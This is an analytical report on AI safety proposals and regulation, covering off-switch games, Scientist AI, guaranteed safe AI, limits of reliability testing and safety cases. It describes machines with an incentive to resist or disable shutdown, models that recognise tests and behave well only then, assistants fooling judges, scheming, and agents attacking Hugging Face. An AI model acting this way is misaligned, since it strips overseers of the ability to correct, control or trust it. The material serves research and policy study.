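A machine that is 99% confident would bypass anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a flaw in how it interprets people, the machine will stop deferring to them when someone ought to stop it.

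Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a related limit of their model, in which the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. His exchange with Russell appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In a simple example, a machine might wrongly believe that people want the universe filled with paperclips and be unsure only about the colour. If people tried to switch it off, it would learn that it had made some mistake. But by its own measure, the best plan would be to keep running, find out people's favourite colour, and make paperclips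 in that colour. Since it can foresee learning the colour, it has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain.

Russell replied that the machine in the example assigns zero probability to everything people really want, and that no one should design a machine that way. He added that a machine whose final idea of human preferences was off by 0.1% would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. He also argued that a machine unsure whether people would let it keep observing would have to ask about that too. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone can write down today would settle far from human values, and that the machine would stop asking once further evidence was not worth gathering, possibly long before it was certain.

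The two mainly disagree about whether a machine could form a badly wrong picture of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Based on the published results, it seems to me that it could.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The error can be much subtler than a goal of making paperclips. Russell himself gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes people choose well would conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid such mistakes, it needs an accurate model of human error, and nobody has a complete one. Yudkowsky's further claim, that such a machine would destroy everything people value, needs much more support than these examples provide. But the off-switch theorem cannot rule out his case, because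 it takes the machine's beliefs as given.

Deference can also fail when the machine knows something the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

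| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So a machine serving a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking her. In this example, the assistant could also tell her which code it has, which would let her decide with full information and raise the average to 2.

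Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. Limited communication is less reliable, and can even make the machine defer less often. This is a serious problem for controlling superintelligence, because a machine much more capable than people will probably know things it cannot fully explain to them.

The theorem also assumes that the machine hears the person correctly and values learning. Neth (2025) questions both assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In one of his examples, an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The gain is so small that a chance of just over 1% of mishearing the user's answer is enough to make booking outright the better choice. Neth adds that a machine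 built to be especially cautious about worst cases may rationally refuse information because it might be misleading.

A possible remedy is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can meet every condition on a standard list for accepting correction, across a broad class of problems in which the machine can disable its switch or tamper with its reward. Nayebi therefore gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself. Success at the task cannot make up for a loss of deference, so deference need not fade as the machine learns. The proof covers the off-switch game, including Garber and colleagues' version. Outside it, designers would still have to define "low impact" and train a network that follows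 the ranking.

### From small games to Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny settings, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

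A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. One part of its network predicts the blueprint, and another predicts the person's next move. A search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses these predictions to simulate possible actions.

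Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, much as chatbots are early in their training, built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Once, AssistanceZero built a wall too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

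This is good evidence that developers can train a network to help someone without being told the person's goal. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows how to fit assistance games into deep learning. But the experiment tested how useful the assistant was, and the assistant had no off switch to disable. The researchers also always knew what counted as success, because every house had a blueprint. The assistant is a deep network, and nobody knows how it would behave outside the game.

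Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a task, the assistant would have to work out what the user wanted, and another model that had read the task description would judge the result. The assistant would get no reward for fooling the user, and asking a clarifying question might increase its reward. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge. This would improve on rewarding whatever raters like, though an assistant could still learn to fool the judge or exploit gaps in the tests.

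The theory has also progressed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proved guarantee for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

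The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The person must also follow a learning algorithm, and the assistant must see the true reward after each round. A real assistant sees only whether its user seems satisfied, which is a large part of the original problem. The person's preferences may change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the result doesn't cover the kind of manipulation that Russell worries about in social media.

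### Scientist AI

Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks the danger comes from building agents. Like Russell, he worries that models pick up human drives from human writing, and he adds that training on human approval teaches them to influence the people who judge them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues instead proposed a Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without trying to cause them.

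Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. A forum post becomes a record that a certain author wrote certain words on a certain date. Direct measurements and checked proofs count as facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all this evidence. It can also draw on intermediate statements that support its estimate, each with a probability of its own.
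3. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the estimate. It asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

A language model trained on the sentence "I do not want anyone to switch me off" becomes more likely to write such sentences. The Predictor would instead treat the sentence as something somebody wrote and infer possible explanations for it. Developers would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. If a forecast of a bank's collapse started a run on the bank, the run could appear in a later dataset as a historical event, but developers could not use it to choose between versions of the Predictor.

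Their main theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If networks with random starting weights are grouped by overall error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* are small but do not measure either. They think *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, all understating the danger, and few random networks would make such errors. They think *C* is small because nothing in training rewards that pattern of errors. Both arguments are plausible, but *R* will be hard to check. Almost no random network predicts well, so researchers cannot generate random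 networks and count how many of the accurate ones are dangerous.

The most important objection is that a network might acquire a goal while learning to predict, without being rewarded for having one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to appear in the Predictor's explanations or produce a pattern of wrong answers, which training penalises. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that their method only partly addresses this. Their argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, not a single unintentional error about a dangerous chemical or deliberate misuse.

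Someone must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough, because it affects only the final check, not what the Predictor learns. This makes the definition less critical than an ordinary agent's objective, but the check would still miss any harm the definition leaves out.

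Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*) and has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The 2026 safety case is still an argument about a design. It lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero has also published experiments on existing models, including evidence that language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity.

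Most customers want AI that can act, but a pure predictor only makes predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI as a guard that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models, and says LawZero is also researching agents built on top of the Predictor. The safety case does not cover those agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the Predictor could estimate the likely consequences before anyone installed it.

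### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, described a family of approaches with three parts in common. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Above some level of risk or capability, Dalrymple and colleagues would make the developer responsible for producing such guarantees.

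For software that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to stay below one in a million. The verifier would check a proof that the software achieves this for every patient the model describes.

This approach does not require anyone to understand a deep network. An ordinary language model could write the pump software and the proof, and the hospital would install the software only if the proof passed. The language model could be opaque, or even hostile, as long as everything it produced was checked before use.

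Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. Under the plan, AI would help experts write world models and specifications, then produce solutions with proofs for limited tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

Critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical world well enough. Engineers can prove that an operating-system kernel is correct because its specification concerns memory and instructions, which other engineers designed. No one has a comparable description of the human body, let alone of an economy or of how a conversation will affect a lonely teenager. If a patient starts taking a drug that the world model leaves out, the proof about the insulin pump is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to that patient.

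Supporters can answer that a world model does not have to be exact, because it can include a wide range of possibilities and the proof can cover all of them. Engineers already design bridges this way, with margins for loads they cannot predict. This answer is convincing for pumps and electricity grids, where people broadly agree on what failure looks like. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose possible effects include almost anything a person could do with advice or an internet connection. If a model covered all of those effects, it might be impossible to prove anything safe.

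Proving theorems has meanwhile become much easier. By late 2026, AI systems were proving research-level theorems in a form that software can check line by line. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checker is a small program that people can examine. The objection that proofs about complicated software would take experts years of work is now a poor reason to reject guaranteed safe AI, though it was reasonable in 2024.

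Writing specifications has not become easier to the same degree. The insulin specification above mentions only low blood sugar, so a pump that never delivers insulin might satisfy it. A checker would accept the proof, and the patient could die. An AI assistant might well notice this gap, and such assistants are useful for searching for absurd ways to satisfy a rule. But people still have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and how much risk to tolerate. If they are trying to control the same AI that drafts the specification, they also have to worry that it will leave gaps on purpose.

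### Would anyone adopt a safer alternative?

Critics of all three proposals object that a safer design will not be used if it is weaker than ordinary models or arrives years after them. The alternatives also have far less funding than ordinary models. At the rate of spending Russell described to the Senate in 2023, all the funding reported for LawZero would have paid for at most about a week of work on language models.

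The objection is weaker where safety makes a product better. AssistanceZero did more useful work than the imitator because it tried to find out what the player wanted. Many users would also prefer a programming assistant that asks about an unclear request over one that guesses. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed systems to remain competitive, and LawZero says its Predictor involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because honesty produces both. That may be true of prediction, but a company choosing between a predictor and an agent that finishes the job is comparing different products.

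Elsewhere, safety does involve a tradeoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra willingness to accept oversight makes a machine less valuable, especially when it has many options. Waiting for approval also slows an agent down. Market competition would give developers a reason to reduce the waiting a little with each new version.

LawZero tries to avoid competing with other developers' agents by selling a guard for them. The guard has to understand what an agent is doing, though it doesn't have to outperform the agent at its job. If an agent finds a new way to break into a computer network, a much weaker Predictor may judge its commands harmless. So the Predictor has to stay reasonably close to the frontier, at least in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, and keeping it there will cost far more than a mathematical safety case.

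The objection is about developers' choices, which depend partly on law and liability. Russell notes that chip makers now routinely verify designs before production, and he expects industries to support strict standards because one company's disaster hurts the whole industry. He is less hopeful about enforcement, since someone who wants to misuse AI could remove the safeguards. A legal requirement could make a slower or more expensive design worth selling, but all three proposals are unfinished, and a requirement could not make them work.

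In 2022, Russell predicted that the field would swing away from pure deep learning over the coming decade, which would have done some of this without regulation. He expected developers to build on logic and probability, and to use trained networks mainly to handle raw data such as images. Such systems would need less training data and be easier to inspect. He also thought failures in flagship projects such as self-driving cars might push the field in this direction.

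The decade has six years left, but so far the field has moved toward large trained networks instead. They now write software, plan long tasks and prove theorems, all work where Russell expected explicit reasoning to have the advantage. Logic has returned mostly as a tool that the networks use, as when a language model writes a proof and a separate program checks it. People can inspect part of that combination, but a trained network still decides what to do.

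## What can developers prove about a learning system, and what do regulators do when it is too little?

Developers can show that a trained network rarely fails at a well-defined job, as long as people use it much as the testers did. They cannot show that catastrophic failures are as rare as engineers require, because the tests would take far too long. No alternative to present methods is finished, so regulators have had to work with this limited evidence. In medicine, aviation, industry and lending, they have usually let a network do a narrow job and kept an older method available.

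### How much testing a safety limit requires

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000.

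Testing is good enough for many everyday faults. A developer can put three million prompts to a chatbot and, if none of the answers is dangerous, claim at most one dangerous answer per million. A service that handles a billion prompts a day might still give up to a thousand dangerous answers a day, but a regulator could at least judge whether that rate is acceptable.

Russell wants governments to set numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe too. He told NDTV that they should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". At a January 2026 webinar, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggested a limit for human extinction of perhaps one in 100 million per year. He reasons from the limits for nuclear power. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025),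 he took one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a meltdown, and put the acceptable chance of extinction ten to a hundred times lower. The columnist Tanit Koch reports him using a different figure for a meltdown, one in a million.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets a limit of one catastrophe in 100 million years would take 300 million years of operation without one. Running many copies at once does not shorten the test, because the limit applies to all copies combined. If a developer intends to run a million copies, each can have only a millionth of the permitted risk, so testing a million at once would still take 300 million years. Nobody would run such a test anyway, because a failure would itself be a catastrophe.

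Other industries also set limits too strict to verify by testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists requirements for airliners and urban trains. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example for automated cars. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to these limits.

| Limit | Failure-free testing needed |
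|---|---|
| Chatbot: one dangerous answer per million prompts | 3 million prompts |
| Automated car: one death per 10 billion miles | 30 billion miles |
| Airliner: one catastrophic failure per billion hours | about 340,000 years |
| Safety computer on an urban train: one failure per trillion hours | about 340 million years |
| Extinction from AI: one in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

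The extinction limit is about as strict as the one engineers already set for a train's safety computer. But a train can reach a safe state by stopping if its computer detects a fault. Switching off an AI system serves the same purpose only if people can still do it.

Russell also said in the 2025 interview that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the heads of Google (10%) and Anthropic (25%), neither with a time period. Spreading 10% evenly over a century gives 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. The factor therefore depends on the executives' guesses about probability and a further guess about timing. If these guesses overstated the annual risk by a factor of a thousand, the actual risk would still be 100 times Russell's limit of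 one in 100 million.

### What engineers found with ordinary software

Engineers faced this problem long before deep learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one such computer would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

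They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. But testers find the easiest bugs first, and each later one takes longer to find. For one experimental program, they calculated that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the failure rate was low enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly. If a system received one input a month and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, they could check it to the same standard in about 16 days. This exception might cover an AI system that made occasional, separate decisions, but it would not cover an agent that works all day, with each action depending on what came before.

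Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They showed that if a system has run for some period without failing, an observer with no other information should give it only an even chance of lasting that long again. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of running for a billion more. Someone who needs confidence in a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must believe before testing that the system will last a million.

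A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same assumption of ignorance gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed next time. A company that had released ten AI models without a catastrophe could claim a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next release would also avoid one. This estimate is generous because the formula treats all products as alike, while each new frontier model is meant to do things the previous one could not.

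Airliners that depend on software still fly safely. Besides reviewing tests, aviation authorities examine how engineers developed the software, and the engineers have to trace its code to written requirements. This gives inspectors something to check, but it does not prove a failure rate of one per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could derive such a rate from a good development process. Nobody can trace the weights of a trained network to requirements in the same way, so its developer has to rely much more on tests.

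### When tests stop resembling use

The 3/*n* rule applies only when the trials are independent and typical of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that engineers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A general-purpose model has about as many environments as users, and people keep finding new uses after release.

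Some users also look for failures on purpose. Trials with ordinary prompts are poor evidence of how a model will handle someone who tries hundreds of phrasings until one gets past the safeguards. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that works against one copy will probably work against the others. A thousand tests of the same weakness provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

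The most serious problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says has become more common. Suppose a model recognises 99 out of every 100 tests, always behaves well in those, and mistakes the rest for real use. Three million clean tests then provide only as much information as 30,000, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The problem is worse in practice because the tester doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

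Regulators have seen a simple version of this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Testing in real use works well for excess pollution because the harm is gradual, but waiting for evidence from real use is a poor way to find out whether people can lose control of a model.

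Developers also have to start counting failure-free trials again with each new version. If they retrain a model after a failure, the earlier trials tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary bug fixes, each of which might introduce a new and worse fault. AI companies release new models every few months, so even a very large testing programme has little time to gather evidence about each one.

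### The argument of Beyond Benchmarks

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, arguing that no benchmark, however large, can assure a regulator that a deep-learning system is safe. In their view, successful regulation depends on a causal theory that links the test to later use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because Newton's second law relates the force of the impact to the car's deceleration. Drug regulators can likewise use the pharmacology of body weight and dose to choose patients for a trial.

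Their example for AI is a talking toy. To test whether it refuses dangerous requests, a regulator writes a list of safe and dangerous ones that are hard to tell apart. By accident, the word "help" appears in every dangerous request and in none of the safe ones. A model could get a perfect score by refusing only requests that contain that word, and still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request doesn't contain it. Real systems have learned rules almost this crude. One model labelled all sports pictures as tennis, and others answered "yes" to any question that began "Do you see a".

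Stanovsky and colleagues argue that even if a regulator keeps its test questions secret, developers will adjust their models until one passes, and that among many attempts some will pass by luck. They also do not think mathematical verification can yet make up for this weakness in testing. Even proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

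They are right about rare failures and new situations, but the general claim is too strong. The 3/*n* rule needs no causal theory. If testers draw their questions at random from real conversations with the toy, a clean result puts an upper bound on its failure rate in such conversations. Medicine often works this way. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades because it helped patients in trials, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Conventional software also lacks the smooth behaviour of a crashing car. Littlewood and Strigini observed that programs fail on particular combinations of events, so surviving a harder test does not guarantee success on an easier one.

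The proposal has two tiers, and neither uses benchmark scores. A human operator would have to oversee the system, approve what it does and take responsibility for the result where a malfunction would be too serious, as with medical devices or border control. Users would decide for themselves, with the help of warning labels like those on cigarettes, where society can accept the risk, as with games and spam filters.

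Human approval works best when the person can judge the output independently and has time to do so, as when a radiologist looks at a scan that software has marked. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead become a "rubber stamp", and they leave preventing this to future research. An agent that takes thousands of actions an hour would make the problem much worse. Stanovsky and colleagues also say they are concerned with malfunction in unfamiliar situations, rather than misuse or failures of alignment. This excludes models that deceive their operators, for which human approval would be least useful.

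### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and industries from aviation to healthcare have since adopted it. Safety cases suit a regulator who cannot write detailed rules, because the developer has to explain why its product is safe and outsiders can challenge that explanation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

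Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the product leaves service. Published work on safety cases for frontier AI mostly starts with a finished model and argues that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers test their products too, but they also point to many earlier design decisions that made an accident less likely. Without such decisions, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies whatever the company has already built.

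They also ask who decides which hazards count. One influential AI framework counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal might cause a small harm in one setting and a huge one in another, so a company that looks only for disasters may ignore the fault while the harm is still small.

This criticism is fair, and developers could easily act on some of it by recording why they chose their training data and methods, and how each choice affected known hazards. But they rarely know how much a change in training reduces a risk, whereas an aircraft engineer knows roughly how much a second hydraulic system reduces the risk of losing control. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer uses human feedback to reduce dangerous answers about weapons, adds another kind of training because the feedback is imperfect, and then decides whether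 to accept the remaining risk. The example gives no way to measure that risk.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what happened when six outsiders examined a real case, published by Google DeepMind for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. Google's argument had two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could, and would also need to understand its own situation.
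2. Tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities to the necessary degree.

The reviewers praised Google for publishing the argument and its tests, but they could not tell exactly what the argument covered. Google had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by the whole company, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. The reviewers could not establish whether Google had used the argument to decide on deployment.

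They also doubted the first step, which Google supported partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google promised threat modelling and examples in its paper, but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They offered counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A model with permission to change important software might do similar damage with one bad change that its supervisors missed.

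The second step, an argument from inability, can support releasing a model only while the model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. A more capable model may acquire them, and developers are trying to build some of them because they make products more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted Google to state what evidence would invalidate the case.

### How doubt limits any safety argument

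The people who write and review a safety case may also make mistakes, and this possibility can easily outweigh the risk they calculate. Strigini gives an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models really do have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight. The analysis was wrong for the other 10%, and their risk is one in 100. A passenger who cannot tell them apart faces a risk of

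0.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>

or about one in 1,000. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the analysis was wrong.

The record of nuclear power suggests that the effect is real. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those years belong to older designs, but the rate is still far above the one in ten million that Russell takes as acceptable.

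Russell's limit on extinction risk, one in 100 million per year, would require extraordinary confidence in a safety argument. Suppose the annual risk of extinction would be 1% if the argument were wrong. A regulator could then accept it only if the chance of a mistake was less than one in a million. Nobody can have that much confidence in a new argument about a new technology. The same reasoning applies to assistance games, Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI, whose proofs all depend on assumptions about the world. Taken literally, Russell's limit would rule out every kind of highly capable AI, including the kinds he wants to replace deep learning.

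Strigini suggests a backup argument showing that the risk stays below some higher bound even if the main claim is false. An AI developer might argue that even a model with bad aims could not get out of an isolated test environment, but the break-in at Hugging Face has made that argument hard to rely on. Strigini also thinks that operating without surprises under strict monitoring should gradually raise confidence. This works well for aircraft because people can still ground the fleet after a crash. It would help much less with a hazard whose first occurrence might leave people unable to correct it.

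### What regulators have done in medicine, aviation, industry and lending

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began with algorithms that stayed the same after approval. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist for diagnosis. In a study of 900 patients, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The FDA could weigh those error rates against the alternative, in which many diabetics never see an eye specialist.

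A 2019 FDA discussion paper noted that the agency had so far typically approved "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. Locking meant that the trial evidence still applied to the software in use, but a manufacturer might need a new review to improve that software. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In these plans, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what harm they might do. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still need one.

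Aviation authorities have also started with systems that do not learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks that engineers train and freeze before use, in roles where they assist a human crew or work with one. If a network that helps a pilot recognise a runway is wrong, the pilot can still fly the aircraft. The guidance excludes systems that keep learning in operation and, for now, more autonomous ones. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI trustworthiness. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI and favours starting with low-risk uses.

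In industry, the main general standard for safety-related electronics and software is IEC 61508. It ranks safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest, which permits at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, though an engineer who can justify the choice to an assessor may still use it. A 2024 international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives more detailed advice, including designs in which conventional software keeps an AI component within safe limits or takes over from it. For example, a factory could let a neural network plan a robot's movements while a simple light barrier cuts the power whenever somebody steps too close.

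According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating level 4 software, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Engineers are therefore expected to combine them with simple design, careful reviews and independent protection.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, either automatically or on request. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this applies however complex the lender's algorithm is, and that a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defense. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 after a change of leadership, but the duty to give reasons does not depend on guidance because it comes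 from the statute and the regulation.

A lender may still use a neural network if it can extract accurate reasons from the network. To get these reasons, many lenders use software that estimates which facts about an applicant counted most. These estimates can be wrong, and applicants have little way to check them. A cautious lender can instead return to a traditional scorecard, which adds points for factors such as income and past repayments and produces reasons automatically.

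### How far these rules carry over to general-purpose models

All these regulators control what people do with a network rather than how engineers train it. This makes their task easier than certifying a frontier model, because they know what the system is for, can say what counts as an error, and can compare its errors with those of a specialist, a pilot or a scorecard. A general-purpose model has no single job on which to base such a comparison. The FDA's authority over software depends largely on the use its maker intends, so a chatbot sold for general purposes can answer medical questions without the review that IDx-DR faced.

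Sector regulators can still deal with many of these uses one at a time. When a hospital installs a chatbot to advise on treatment, for example, a regulator can demand evidence for that use. This approach does not cover dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use, such as agents attacking another company during an internal test.

Locking a model also achieves less than locking an eye-disease detector. Most developers already fix a model's weights when they release it, but its behaviour can still change with the documents it reads, the notes it keeps, the tools people give it and the other agents it meets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to cooperate by exchanging messages, and a rule against learning in service would not have stopped them. Change control may be more useful. A developer could agree in advance which increases in capability, new tools or new permissions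 would require another review. But training on more data or with more computing power can produce abilities the developer did not plan, so the developer may not know beforehand which changes to list.

The lack of a fallback is a bigger problem for a ban on the method than for a ban on the next model. If the FDA rejects a retina scanner, specialists can still examine eyes. No older technique can translate, write software and answer questions the way a language model does, and businesses that have reorganised around such models could not quickly return to doing that work by hand. But if a regulator only refuses permission for a new model, customers miss an improvement and can keep using the predecessor, which has at least some record in use. That record doesn't show that the predecessor meets the safety standards in the table, but keeping it in use adds less new risk than replacing it with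 a more capable model.

The lending rule comes closest to what Russell wants, because it makes the company using a model responsible for understanding it. According to Stellar Moments, he says AI companies argue that governments must not impose any requirement on risk because the companies do not know how to meet one. He compares them to an airline industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and asks for an exemption because it cannot explain why the birds keep eating some of the passengers. Lenders, however, could obey the credit rule as soon as it applied, because they already had scorecards. A frontier developer that had to prove control of its next model would have to keep selling the old one, or something weaker, until someone worked out how to prove control.

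## What happened when other hazards were restricted before a safe substitute existed?

Governments have often restricted a hazard before anyone had a safe substitute, with mixed results. American carmakers met most of a pollution standard about five years late, after their executives had called it ruinous. California gave up its first quota for electric cars, and Congress blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin. California's ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until someone shows how to dispose of their waste, has been in place for fifty years.

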